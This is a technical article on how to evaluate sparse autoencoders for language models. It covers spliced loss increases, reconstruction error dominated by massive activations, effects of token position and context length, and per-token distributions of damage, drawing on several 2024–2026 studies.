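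The preference for the median therefore doesn't carry over to SAEs, since a splice is a test of fidelity. Even in the first experiment, the twelfth pass had the lowest median, but the fourth had the lowest mean and 95th percentile and was the most accurate. The advice to report several summaries does carry over, as long as the evaluator computes them on the deltas. Suppose three tokens have losses of 0, 1 and 2 nats before the splice and 2, 0 and 1 after it. Every percentile of the loss is unchanged, but the deltas are 2, −1 and −1.

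### What each summary reveals

The table applies the common summaries to the two cases with a mean increase of 0.08 nats.

| Summary of the deltas | All 1,000 tokens lose 0.08 nats | Ten tokens lose 8 nats | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08 | 0.08 | The total increase | How the increase is spread |
| Median | 0.08 | 0 | The effect on a typical token | Damage to fewer than half the tokens |
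| 95th percentile | 0.08 | 0 | Damage to more than one token in 20 | Rarer damage |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.08 | 8 | How severe rare damage is | Where in the text it falls |
| Share of the increase in the worst 1% | 1% | 100% | How concentrated the increase is | How large it is |
| Mean at each position | Flat | Peaks if the ten tokens stand at similar positions | Early or late damage | Differences between texts |

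The mean is more useful alongside percentiles. If the mean increase is 0.08 nats and the median and 95th percentile are both zero, the worst 5% of tokens account for at least the whole increase, because the loss did not rise on the others. Higher percentiles show how severe the damage is on those tokens. A user's table on Hugging Face, *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, includes two compressed versions of Llama 4 Scout with similar mean KL divergences (0.217 and 0.185) and medians (0.067 and 0.060), but 99.9th percentiles of 11.7 and 4.2.

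The share in the worst 1% is the easiest to misread, partly because negative deltas can push it above 100%. If the loss fell by 0.04 nats on each of the other 990 tokens, the ten damaged tokens would account for 198% of the net increase. Dividing by the sum of the positive deltas avoids this. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, show that samples from a heavy-tailed distribution of positive values also understate the share on average. In their example, the top 1% holds 66% of the total, but the average share was 41% in samples of 1,000 values and 61% in samples of 100 million. The bias shrinks quickly for tails lighter than the very heavy one they chose, but a larger evaluation can still give a higher share only because it includes more tokens.

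A curve of the mean delta by position shows where in the text the loss rises, but each point is an average over texts. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that the average loss falls smoothly during training although the model learns individual tokens in separate steps. Similarly, a smooth rise along the text could come from sudden jumps at different positions in different texts.

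### The same problem in reconstruction error

The FVU is an average too, and a single direction can dominate it. In many models, massive activations put nearly all the variance along the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan split the FVU into a part along PC1 and a part for everything else. The two parts of each error vector are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole, and the same holds for each activation's distance from the mean. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

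FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_rest

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In these experiments, the error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Without that term,

FVU_rest / FVU_total ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for all other directions. The SAEs fail to explain 33.0% of that remainder, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance, so by the usual score they explain 99.96%. The formula predicts that measuring error as a share of total variance understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 893, and the measured factor was 891.5.

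The factor differs greatly between models, as shown by four of the nine that Delisle and Tan measured. All the SAEs used up to 64 active features per token.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Spliced loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
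| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAEs have a total FVU 180 times lower than the Gemma SAEs, yet splicing in a Qwen SAE raises the loss more. Measuring FVU outside PC1 removes the distortion PC1 causes, but it doesn't predict the loss increase across models either. Pythia-70M has the lowest FVU outside PC1 and the largest loss increase of the four models.

A few tokens can also account for much of the error outside PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the longest activation vectors have, on average, 18 times as much squared error outside PC1 as ordinary tokens, and they contribute about 26% of the total. In GPT-2, the corresponding 1.4% of tokens contribute less than 1%. Excluding such tokens from an evaluation would therefore change the measured error much more for Qwen than for GPT-2.

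## Measured loss increases by position in the text

Three studies from 2024 measured the effect of SAEs at each position in a text, and they seem to disagree about the beginning. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found a significantly larger loss increase at the first position than elsewhere. In Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum and colleagues found signs of a slightly smaller increase at the first few tokens. Gurnee's post *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, also about GPT-2 small, breaks down the KL divergence by position. The Gemma study left the single token with massive activations out of its results, which explains most of the disagreement.

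### The first position in GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on activations from many places in GPT-2 small, using texts of 64 tokens. Before encoding a vector, they subtracted the average of its coordinates and rescaled it to length 1. They computed the FVU on these rescaled vectors, so every token counts equally regardless of its original vector's length.

Later tokens were harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues suspect that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. A TopK SAE can use only k features at any position, so extra features would add to its error.

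The first position was by far the easiest to reconstruct, yet after splicing in the reconstructions, it had significantly worse loss and KL divergence than the rest. At most layers, massive activations made its vector more than ten times as long as the others. At the earliest layers and the last one, its vector had a more ordinary length, and its reconstruction error and loss increase were also more typical.

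Gao and colleagues found that the loss rose more when they spliced in an SAE at a later layer. This held even in the last two layers, where the reconstruction error fell.

### Replaced first or scored first

Gao and colleagues write that "first position token loss is more severely affected by ablation", where ablation means substituting the reconstruction. They don't specify whether "first position" is where they replaced the activation vector or where they measured the loss. The natural reading is that they replaced every vector and measured the loss on the model's prediction from the first token, which is its guess at the second. But they explain the result by the first vector's importance for other tokens, which would also fit an experiment in which they replaced only the first vector and averaged the loss over the text.

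Their explanation is that the large component of the first vector is "important for loss on other tokens but not the current token". They add that the last layer may subtract this component before the model makes its prediction.

If the first position is the scored one, some invented numbers show how a well-reconstructed vector could do so much damage. Suppose ordinary vectors have a length of 100 and the first has a length of 1,000. The SAE leaves 15% of the squared length unexplained at an ordinary token, but only 1% at the first. Splicing requires scaling the reconstructions back up, so the errors have these lengths:

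ordinary token: √0.15 × 100 ≈ 39

first token: √0.01 × 1,000 = 100

At the next layer, the first token's error does little harm because it rotates the vector by at most 6 degrees, compared with up to 23 degrees at an ordinary token. Near the end of the model, a layer cancels the massive component. If the rest of the first vector is about as long as an ordinary vector, the error is then as long as what remains of the vector, which the model uses to predict the second token. Yet the reconstruction score at this position was 15 times better than elsewhere.

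If the first position is the replaced one, the error must instead have turned the first vector far enough to disturb the attention sink.

### Testing the explanation

Rescaling changes which errors training reduces. In the example, the first token's squared error is 10,000 in original units, compared with 1,500 at an ordinary token, so training on unscaled vectors would focus heavily on reducing the first token's error. After rescaling, the two errors are 0.01 and 0.15, so the first token adds little to the training loss.

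Measurements by Delisle and Tan fit this account. Delisle and Tan divided the FVU outside PC1 by the total FVU for a GPT-2 SAE that Gao and colleagues released. The ratio was 1.03 for rescaled vectors and 10.9 in original units. If PC1 holds about 97% of the variance in original units, as it does at a nearby layer, a ratio of 10.9 means that two-thirds of the squared error lies along PC1, compared with almost none in the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on unscaled vectors.

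Those SAEs also had small errors outside PC1 at the first token. In GPT-2, about one token per text had a very long vector. The mean squared error outside PC1 was 247 for these tokens and 576 for other tokens, even though about 63 of the 64 features active at the long-vector tokens pointed partly along PC1.

Delisle and Tan also compared the two kinds of training directly in GPT-2. SAEs trained on rescaled vectors had almost the same total FVU as the standard ones (0.0044 and 0.0043), but splicing them in gave an average loss 0.015 nats higher, or about one nat per text. This difference could come from one badly damaged prediction in each text or from a small increase everywhere, and the average doesn't show which. The effect also varies between models. When they subtracted the coordinate average as well, as Gao and colleagues did, the loss rose by 0.15 nats in Qwen-2.5-7B but fell by 0.004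 in Gemma-2-2B.

A test without an SAE measured how much GPT-2 depends on the massive component. Setting every token's component along PC1 to the average for its position raised the loss by only 0.004 nats. The component therefore carries almost no information about the particular text, which supports the claim that it doesn't help with the current token.

Setting it to the average over all positions removes nearly all of the massive activation at the first token. This raised the loss by 0.80 nats. If the texts had about 70 predictions each, as in their splicing test, the total loss per text rose by roughly 56 nats. A single prediction could not plausibly add that much, since guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. Most of the increase must therefore have fallen on later tokens, as Gao and colleagues' explanation implies. But the edit also shifted the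 vectors of ordinary tokens, so a damaged attention sink may not account for all of the increase.

The errors an SAE makes at the first token can be much less harmful than this. Delisle and Tan trained "bypass" SAEs, which leave the PC1 component unchanged and reconstruct only the rest. In GPT-2, these SAEs also had less than half the usual squared error outside PC1 at the tokens with long vectors. Yet the loss increase from splicing fell only from 0.081 to 0.074 nats, or by about half a nat out of 5.5 per text. The first-token errors that bypass removes therefore account for less than a tenth of the loss increase for SAEs trained on unscaled GPT-2 vectors. Gao and colleagues' result may depend on their rescaling.

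### Reconstruction and loss along a text in Gemma 2

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each and, for this analysis, kept the results for each position separate. They excluded special tokens, including the BOS token, so their curves start with ordinary text.

The reconstruction error was close to zero at the start of the text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. How it changed after that depended on what the SAE was reconstructing. The table covers SAEs with about 131,000 features at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Other layers, sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves.

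| What the SAE reconstructs | Reconstruction error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP output | Peaks at about the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention contributes most when it has a lot of earlier text to draw on, whereas MLP layers often do local processing, such as detecting short sequences of words. Gao and colleagues suggested that later positions in the residual stream contain more features. Based on the MLP curve, this doesn't seem to hold for MLP outputs beyond the tenth token.

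These curves show squared error rather than FVU. Squared error can rise because the vectors vary more at later positions, even if the SAE explains the same share of the variance. Delisle and Tan measured FVU outside PC1 for a released Pythia-160M SAE, leaving out the first position. It was 0.203 in chunks of 128 tokens and 0.191 in chunks of 512, so by this measure the longer chunks were slightly easier to reconstruct.

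Lieberum and colleagues found the loss increase too noisy to reliably measure the effect of position. They saw signs of a slightly smaller increase at the first few tokens, particularly for residual stream SAEs, possibly because an early prediction can draw on only a few replaced vectors, while a late one can be affected by errors in hundreds.

### Why the loss curve is so noisy

The Gemma evaluation contains about 2.1 million tokens, but only 2,048 at each position. If the per-token changes in loss are independent and have the same variance at every position, the standard error of the mean at one position is 32 times (√1,024) that of the overall mean.

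Suppose the per-token changes in loss have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats. The standard error would be 0.0006 nats for the overall mean and 0.018 nats for the mean at a single position, giving that position a 95% interval of ±0.035 nats. If the typical increase were 0.08 nats, an increase of 0.06 nats at the third token could not be distinguished from it. Reducing the standard error at each position to 0.005 nats would take 25,600 texts.

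Correlations between deltas from the same text make the overall mean less precise, but they don't affect the standard error at a single position, where all 2,048 deltas come from different texts. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard error at a single position is about 10 times that of the overall mean, instead of 32 times.

Averaging over neighbouring positions would reduce the standard error. Pooling the first eight tokens gives 16,384 deltas, for a standard error of about 0.006 nats if the deltas are independent and the standard deviation stays the same. However, averaging would also flatten a sharp peak or dip at a single position.

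### KL divergence by position

Gurnee replaced the vectors at every position, one layer at a time, in about 16,000 texts of 128 tokens. This gives nearly eight times as many samples per position as in the Gemma study, so the standard error is about 2.8 times smaller if the values vary equally in both studies.

KL divergence also removes the noise from which token happened to come next. This makes it the better measure for finding small differences between positions, as long as the text is reasonably close to the model's predictions.

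As in the test that replaced only token 32, Gurnee compared each reconstruction with a random change of the same size. The gap in KL divergence between the two showed "some relationship with absolute position", but Gurnee doesn't say in words whether it was larger for early or late tokens, or by how much. Comparing changes of equal size only partly controls for variation in reconstruction error along a text, because Gurnee also found a larger gap where the reconstruction was worse.

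### Why the studies seem to disagree

| | Gao and colleagues | Lieberum and colleagues | Gurnee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 | GPT-2 small |
| Tokens per text | 64 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Token with massive activations | Included | Left out of the results | Included |
| Measure after splicing | Loss and KL | Loss | KL |
| Finding about position | Worse at the first position | Perhaps slightly better at the first few tokens | Some relationship |

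The GPT-2 and Gemma 2 results differ mainly because "early tokens" means different things in the two studies. In GPT-2, the first token of the text carries the massive activations, and Gao and colleagues included it. In Gemma 2, the BOS token carries most of them. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component's share of the variance in Gemma-2-2B fell from 77% to 15% when they left out special tokens. The first few tokens on the Gemma curves are therefore ordinary tokens with little text before them. In both studies, the error in reconstructing such tokens in the residual stream rises along the text. Evidence on how the loss increase changes over these tokens comes only from the Gemma study and is weak.

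The two studies also treat long vectors differently. Gao and colleagues rescaled each vector separately, which allows large errors in original units at the first token. Lieberum and colleagues divided all vectors by the same number and left the BOS token out of both training and the results. They don't specify whether the splice still replaced the BOS vector. If it did, errors there could have affected every position they scored.

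Gao and colleagues used much shorter texts, so a loss increase on the first prediction would also count about 16 times as much in their average as in an average over 1,024 tokens.

### What later work adds

Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor to the Gemma SAEs in December 2025 for the newer Gemma 3 models. The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) again uses 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens and leaves out special tokens, but it reports the loss increase only as an average. Delisle and Tan (2026) also report average loss increases. The position results described here therefore come from older models, GPT-2 (2019) and Gemma 2 (2024).

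The 2026 work helps show where the GPT-2 result might carry over. The table compares PC1's share of the variance with and without the first position and special tokens. Its last column gives the loss increase after Delisle and Tan set each token's PC1 component to the average for its position.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first and special tokens left out | Loss increase with position averages (nats) |
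|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% | 0.003 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.143 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1.859 |

In the first three models, massive activations occur almost entirely at the start of the text, so a curve of loss increase by position can separate their effect from that of ordinary tokens. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they also occur at other tokens, whose positions vary between texts. Averaging by position mixes these tokens with ordinary ones, so any increase in loss at them would be spread along the curve instead of forming a peak.

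How the evaluator prepares the text can move a model from one group to the other. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without adding a BOS token, the first principal component still accounted for 91% of the variance after they excluded the first position.

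## Measured loss increases beyond the training context length

An SAE can raise the loss very little on texts of its training length and still fail badly on longer ones. Researchers discovered this by accident in early 2024, when two evaluations of the same SAEs gave very different losses.

### A failed replication

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. Each SAE reconstructs the residual stream as it enters one layer of the model, so the SAE for layer 0 reconstructs only the embeddings. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in windows of 128 tokens. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with its SAE reconstruction gave a loss between 3.32 and 3.57 nats, depending on the layer, compared with 3.3 for the original model.

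Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tried to reproduce these figures for two of the SAEs and posted the results in the comments. The table shows the second attempt, which also used OpenWebText.

| | Loss, Bloom | Loss, Marks | Active features, Bloom | Active features, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3.33 | 6.45 | 14.7 | 15 |
| Layer 7 | 3.45 | 4.38 | 57.3 | 59.2 |

Marks thought a bug was equally likely in either person's code. Bloom thought there was an 80% chance of a simple cause, such as padding tokens or activations from the wrong place in the model. Logan Riggs found the cause by plotting performance against token position, which showed a marked drop after 128 tokens. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on 128-token texts, while Marks had used texts of any length. When Marks cut the texts to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

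The average of 6.45 nats understates the loss at later positions. If Marks's texts filled GPT-2's whole window of 1,024 tokens and the first 128 had an average loss of 3.33, the remaining 896 had an average loss of 6.9. A loss of 6.9 is equivalent to guessing among about 1,000 equally likely tokens, compared with about 28 for a loss of 3.33.

Marks suggested reporting the loss increase both at the training length and on texts of arbitrary length. The SAEs did well on the task they were trained for, but anyone who used them on ordinary inputs would see things "go off the rails pretty quickly".

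### The loss at each position

Anders and Bloom followed this up later in February 2024. They spliced Bloom's SAEs into GPT-2 small and ran the model on 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText in 1,024-token windows. They averaged the results at each position except the first and last.

The reconstruction error, the number of active features and the loss increase all followed reasonable trends up to position 128, then rose steeply. Within the training length, by contrast, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error in Gemma 2's residual stream levels off after an initial rise.

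The SAEs for roughly layers 1 to 4 deteriorated much more at late positions than those for later layers. Anders first looked only at positions that were powers of two, where everything above 128 looked terrible. Plotting every position, as Riggs had recommended, showed that the last layers stayed good until about position 200, while layer 0 was good only up to the training length.

The curves can show a large rise but not exactly where it begins. With about 98 texts and an assumed standard deviation of 0.8 nats in the per-token deltas, the mean at one position has a 95% interval of about ±0.16 nats. This noise could hide a small increase between positions 128 and 200 in the late layers.

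The first version of the loss figure also seemed to show spliced models with a lower loss than the original. After a reader asked about this, Anders traced it to a bug in the plotting script and replaced the figure. The correction didn't change the finding about long contexts.

The growing number of active features may also explain an oddity in Marks's results. Marks's feature counts nearly matched Bloom's, but they should have differed on long texts. Marks's code probably counted features on short texts and used long texts only to measure the loss.

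Two tests of word prediction fit the same pattern. On the short passages of Lambada, GPT-2 small got 26.6% of the answers right. Splicing in an early-layer SAE barely changed this, but late-layer SAEs lowered it noticeably. Anders and Bloom then used 1,000 prompts from the Children's Book Test, which gives the model 20 sentences of context and a further sentence with a missing word. GPT-2 small got 41.9% right. Its accuracy fell to about 0% with early-layer SAEs and to about two-thirds of its original level with late-layer SAEs. The two tests differ in more than length, so this is weaker evidence than the curves, but late-layer SAEs did more damage on the short passages and early-layer SAEs did more on the long ones, as expected from the curves.

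Because attention is causal, a single run on long texts also gives the loss increase at the training length. However, the loss increase for token 500 can reflect errors at all 371 replaced positions from 129 to 499. Early-layer errors pass through more attention layers, which may be one reason they raise the loss more. The early-layer SAEs also had the worst reconstruction error, so this can't be the only reason.

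### Position embeddings the SAE never saw

Training exposed Bloom's SAEs to only the first 128 of GPT-2's 1,024 learned position vectors. A commenter on Anders and Bloom's post asked whether the SAEs simply couldn't represent the others.

At layer 0, there is direct evidence for this. The SAE's input is just a token vector t plus a position vector p, so before the threshold, the value of a feature with encoder weights w and bias b is

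z = w · t + w · p + b

The feature is active when z is positive. If the feature stands for a token, training has to keep w · p from activating it on the wrong tokens, but only at the 128 positions that occur in training. Training has not constrained w · p at position 500. If this term wrongly activated 1% of the SAE's 24,576 features there, the number of active features would rise from about 12 to more than 250, and the decoder would add all of their directions to the reconstruction.

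Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, generated the layer-0 input for every combination of token and position, which was possible because that input is just the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. They found about 50 features that responded to position, most of them covering a range of neighbouring positions. Beyond position 128, features for much earlier positions became active again. Token features also responded to the wrong tokens. For example, one that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responded to the word fragment "leep" late in a text. The reconstruction error was significantly worse than that of a random vector of similar length.

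They distinguish two errors: the SAE can't reproduce the new position vectors, and those vectors interfere with features the SAE has already learned. They suspect that a little more training on longer texts might fix both. Their experiments cover feature activations and reconstruction but not the spliced loss.

### What goes wrong in later layers

Anders agreed that position embeddings explain most of the error at layer 0 but doubted that they explain the error at later layers. Activations there are about ten times as large as at layer 0, so the original position vector is only a small part of what the SAE has to reconstruct. If the SAE left out a component one tenth as long as the activation, the squared error would be only about 1% of the activation's squared length.

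This argument shows that the missing embedding itself isn't the main error, but position could still be the cause. The layer-0 results show that an unfamiliar position vector can activate the wrong features and produce an error much larger than the vector. Later layers also compute new values from the position vector and can enlarge it, as the first MLP layer does at the first token.

As a test, the commenter proposed adding the position vector back to each reconstruction before splicing it in, which Anders thought would be valuable. If the loss increase disappeared, the missing vector would be the cause. If it didn't, the result would be ambiguous, because adding the vector back doesn't remove the features that the vector wrongly activated.

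The other explanation is that activations late in a text differ from the training activations in more general ways, for instance because the model has more preceding text to use. One participant in the discussion thought that the encoder could no longer separate real features from noise in these activations, and that position features were probably only part of the problem. Bloom had noticed anecdotally that the number of active features sometimes grows along a prompt.

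Anders and Bloom tested one simple form of this idea, that later activations might have unusual norms. The norms were only very slightly smaller than those of earlier activations, and the reconstruction error did not obviously depend on the norm. The later activations could still point in unfamiliar directions.

A gradual change in the content of the text can't explain the failure at layer 0, where the vectors contain nothing from earlier tokens. It could contribute in later layers, especially the last ones, where performance remained good until about position 200. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the tokens in a short text position vectors from beyond 128, leaving the first token unchanged to preserve the attention sink. The amount of earlier text would stay the same, so any new loss increase would have to come from position.

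Readers disagreed about what the failure means for uses of SAEs such as detecting when a model starts to behave deceptively. One saw it as further evidence that SAEs are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Another replied that unfamiliar behaviour doesn't necessarily involve unfamiliar activations.

### Models with rotary positions

Most current models use rotary embeddings instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. Rotary embeddings rotate each query and key inside an attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position, so position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. An SAE on the residual stream of such a model therefore receives no new position vector at token 129.

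Marks ran the same analysis on an SAE for Pythia-70M, which has rotary embeddings, and didn't find the drop. That SAE had also been trained differently, on texts of varying length up to 128 tokens. One commenter guessed that the failure requires both learned position vectors and training only on short texts. Chughtai and Lau think the problem may not matter much for modern models.

The residual stream of rotary models still contains information about position. Delisle and Tan tested how well activation vectors predict a token's position in texts of up to 128 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Gemma 2 models, the scores were between 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Activations at late positions could therefore still differ from those an SAE was trained on, even without unfamiliar position vectors.

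### Reconstruction on longer texts

Pythia-160M also uses rotary position embeddings. Delisle and Tan tested its released SAE on texts of up to 2,049 tokens. The figures below include first tokens.

| Tokens per text | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |

The total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is five times higher on the longest texts than on the shortest, but the FVU outside the first principal component (PC1) is slightly lower. Total FVU rises because PC1, which is easy to reconstruct, accounts for less of the variance in long texts.

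Most of that change occurs because first tokens, which have massive activations, make up a smaller share of all tokens when texts are longer. Their share is 0.78% at 128 tokens per text, 0.20% at 512 and 0.05% at 2,049, falling by a factor of about four at each step. The ratio of variance along PC1 to all other variance falls almost as fast, from 7.1 to 2.0 to 0.49.

Without first tokens, total FVU still rises from 0.040 at 128 tokens to 0.086 at 512, so they explain only part of the increase. Other tokens in Pythia also have massive activations, and if their number per text stays roughly constant, longer texts dilute them in the same way.

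If the SAE had been trained on short texts, the stable FVU outside PC1 would be evidence against a failure like GPT-2's, because most tokens in the longest texts would be past the training length. However, these measurements are averages over whole texts and don't include the spliced loss.

The most direct test in a larger rotary model is in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which released 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained the SAEs on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested them on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a long-text benchmark. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The deterioration had levelled off by about 8,192 tokens.

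This is a mild decline at eight times the training length, whereas GPT-2's early-layer SAEs broke down soon after 128 tokens. The long documents also came from a different source than the training text, which may account for some of the 12%.

He et al. measured the spliced loss on ordinary texts but did not measure it by position on the long ones. One middle-layer SAE increased the loss on ordinary texts by 0.162 nats. If that increase grew in proportion to the squared error, it would be about 0.18 nats at the end of an 8,192-token text. That proportionality is only an assumption, and to predict late tokens the model may also have to retrieve information from among thousands of earlier replaced vectors.

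*Breaking the Block* (2025) compares two SAEs trained on dialogues for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with texts cut at 2,048 tokens and the other at 8,192. When their reconstructions were spliced into the model, the mean KL divergences differed by only about 1%. But 96.6% of the training dialogues were no longer than 2,048 tokens, so the two SAEs were trained on nearly the same data, and a problem in the few long dialogues would barely change an average over all tokens.

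No one appears to have published a curve of spliced loss by position beyond 1,024 tokens for a rotary model, even in 2025 or 2026. Judging by the reconstruction results, a collapse like GPT-2's is unlikely in Llama-3.1-8B up to 8,192 tokens, but that model accepts about 128,000.

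## Measured loss increases token by token

A curve of loss by position averages over many texts, so it can't show whether a few tokens account for most of the extra loss. The most detailed published look at individual tokens is still Gurnee's post from March 2024. It reports that the damage from splicing shifts the whole distribution of tokens, but also that some reconstructions are ordinary and others very bad, and these two findings seem to contradict each other.

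### A shift in the whole distribution

Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on two million tokens of text, once with activations replaced by reconstructions from Bloom's SAEs and once with random errors of the same size. In the residual stream, the mean KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the SAE reconstructions as with the random errors, depending on the layer. The mean loss increase was two to four times as high.

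The length of the reconstructions did not cause this. When Gurnee rescaled each original vector to the length of its reconstruction without changing its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero, as expected if normalization removes length.

Gurnee then plotted histograms of the per-token KL for both kinds of error. The histograms group all values above 1 nat together, so Gurnee added the 99.9th percentile to describe the tail. A second set shows the change in loss and gives the mean instead of the percentile. Gurnee concluded that the whole distribution had shifted, "rather than a few outliers driving the mean increase".

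This conclusion is about the difference between SAE errors and random errors, so it doesn't imply that the damage is spread evenly over tokens. Suppose, for example, that the KL under random errors is log-normal, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in its logarithm, and that SAE errors triple it at every token.

| | Random errors | SAE errors |
|---|---|---|
| Median KL (nats) | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| Mean KL (nats) | 0.040 | 0.120 |
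| 99.9th percentile (nats) | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of the total from the worst 1% of tokens | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the total from the worst 10% of tokens | 59% | 59% |

Every part of the distribution has shifted, so outliers don't explain the difference between the two means. But in both columns, a tenth of the tokens contribute more than half of the total.

The few tokens whose loss rises most probably contribute little to the mean increase in GPT-2. At layer 6, Bloom measured a mean increase of about 0.14 nats. If loss rose by 10 nats on the worst 0.1% of tokens, nearly the loss from guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary, those tokens would contribute 0.01 nats to the mean, or 7% of the increase. The worst 1% or 10% could still account for much more.

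### Ordinary and very bad reconstructions

Gurnee also replaced the layer 6 vector of only the token at position 48. For each example, Gurnee tried the SAE reconstruction and 500 random vectors at the same distance from the original, then calculated how many standard deviations the SAE's KL was from the random vectors' average.

Many of the SAE reconstructions did about as much damage as an average random error, and many did far more. The average ratio of SAE damage to random-error damage therefore doesn't describe a typical token.

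One reader of the post suggested that later layers read the activation vector along certain feature directions and ignore small changes as noise. A random error is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so it would barely change any reading. An SAE error would fall mostly on a few features and could push their readings past the noise threshold. Gurnee replied that the plot was too variable for this theory, which predicts that the SAE's KL should always be in the tail of the random distribution and that the random errors should all have similar effects.

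Another reader suggested that the SAE has learned only some of the model's features, so its reconstructions leave out others entirely. Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. It could explain the mixture, since a reconstruction would be ordinary when the SAE has learned the features that matter and very bad when it lacks an important one.

### How a few bad reconstructions can affect most predictions

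The two tests also replaced different numbers of vectors. For the histograms, Gurnee replaced all of them, so errors from more than a hundred tokens could affect a prediction late in the text. The other test replaced only the vector at position 48, so it introduced only one error.

Suppose 10% of reconstructions are very bad, independently of each other, and each prediction depends noticeably on 20 replaced tokens. The chance that at least one of the 20 is very bad is

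1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Most predictions would then suffer, although 90% of the reconstructions are fine. So a heavy tail of errors over replaced positions can become a general shift in loss over scored positions. Both numbers are invented, but the mechanism depends only on errors spreading to later tokens, which Gurnee confirmed in the test at token 32.

### Rises and falls on Lambada

For each of their 1,000 Lambada prompts and each layer, Anders and Bloom recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word, which is the per-token delta with its sign reversed. Unlike KL divergence, this shows whether the correct word became more or less likely.

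On average, the probability of the correct word fell more at later layers. The changes varied most at layers 3 and 9, a few layers from either end of the model. Anders and Bloom found no strong effect of the prompt itself. They described the SAE errors as quasi-random because the prediction for the same prompt could improve at one layer and get worse at another.

Gurnee found that the best predictor of how badly the SAE at one layer handled a token was how badly the SAEs at other layers handled it. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent conflict, because KL doesn't show whether the correct word became more or less likely. If splicing at each layer changed the correct word's probability by a factor of two, up at some layers and down at others, the prompt would have a high KL at every layer, but the probability would not consistently rise or fall.

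The average loss increase over a prompt was a poor predictor of how splicing affected the answer. Anders and Bloom sorted the prompts by whether only the original model, only the spliced model, both or neither got the answer right. All four groups had roughly the same distributions of average loss increases and reconstruction errors. On some prompts, splicing lowered the probability of the correct word but lowered the probability of the original model's preferred words even more, so only the spliced model answered correctly.

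For each SAE feature, they also averaged the change in log-probability over the prompts in which the feature was active. A small share of features had a positive average. Far fewer were active more often on prompts that improved than on prompts that got worse. For the other features with a positive average, a few large improvements outweighed many small declines, so the changes also had a long tail on the improvement side.

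Results on the Children's Book Test, whose prompts are longer than the sequences the SAEs were trained on, varied much more at layers 2 to 5. Splicing could eliminate the model's chance of giving the right answer or, in rare cases, make that answer far more likely. At these layers, the answer's probability fell very sharply for a group of prompts whose activation vectors had unusually large norms. A subset of inputs seems to account for much of the damage there, but the SAEs were already failing under these conditions.

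### Are the worst tokens rare ones?

Gurnee ranked tokens by a quantity called the KL gap:

gap = KL with the SAE reconstruction − KL with a random error of equal size

Among tokens that occurred at least five times, Gurnee listed the 20 with the highest average gap at layer 6. They had no obvious pattern, and the gap varied a lot between occurrences of the same token. Gurnee took this to mean that the failures depend more on context than on the token.

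The correlation between a token's frequency and its gap was approximately zero. One reader thought the 20 tokens looked rare and that perhaps the model knew little about them, and Gurnee had first thought so too. That impression came from noise in the averages. An average over five occurrences is much less reliable than one over thousands, so rare tokens fill both ends of the ranking.

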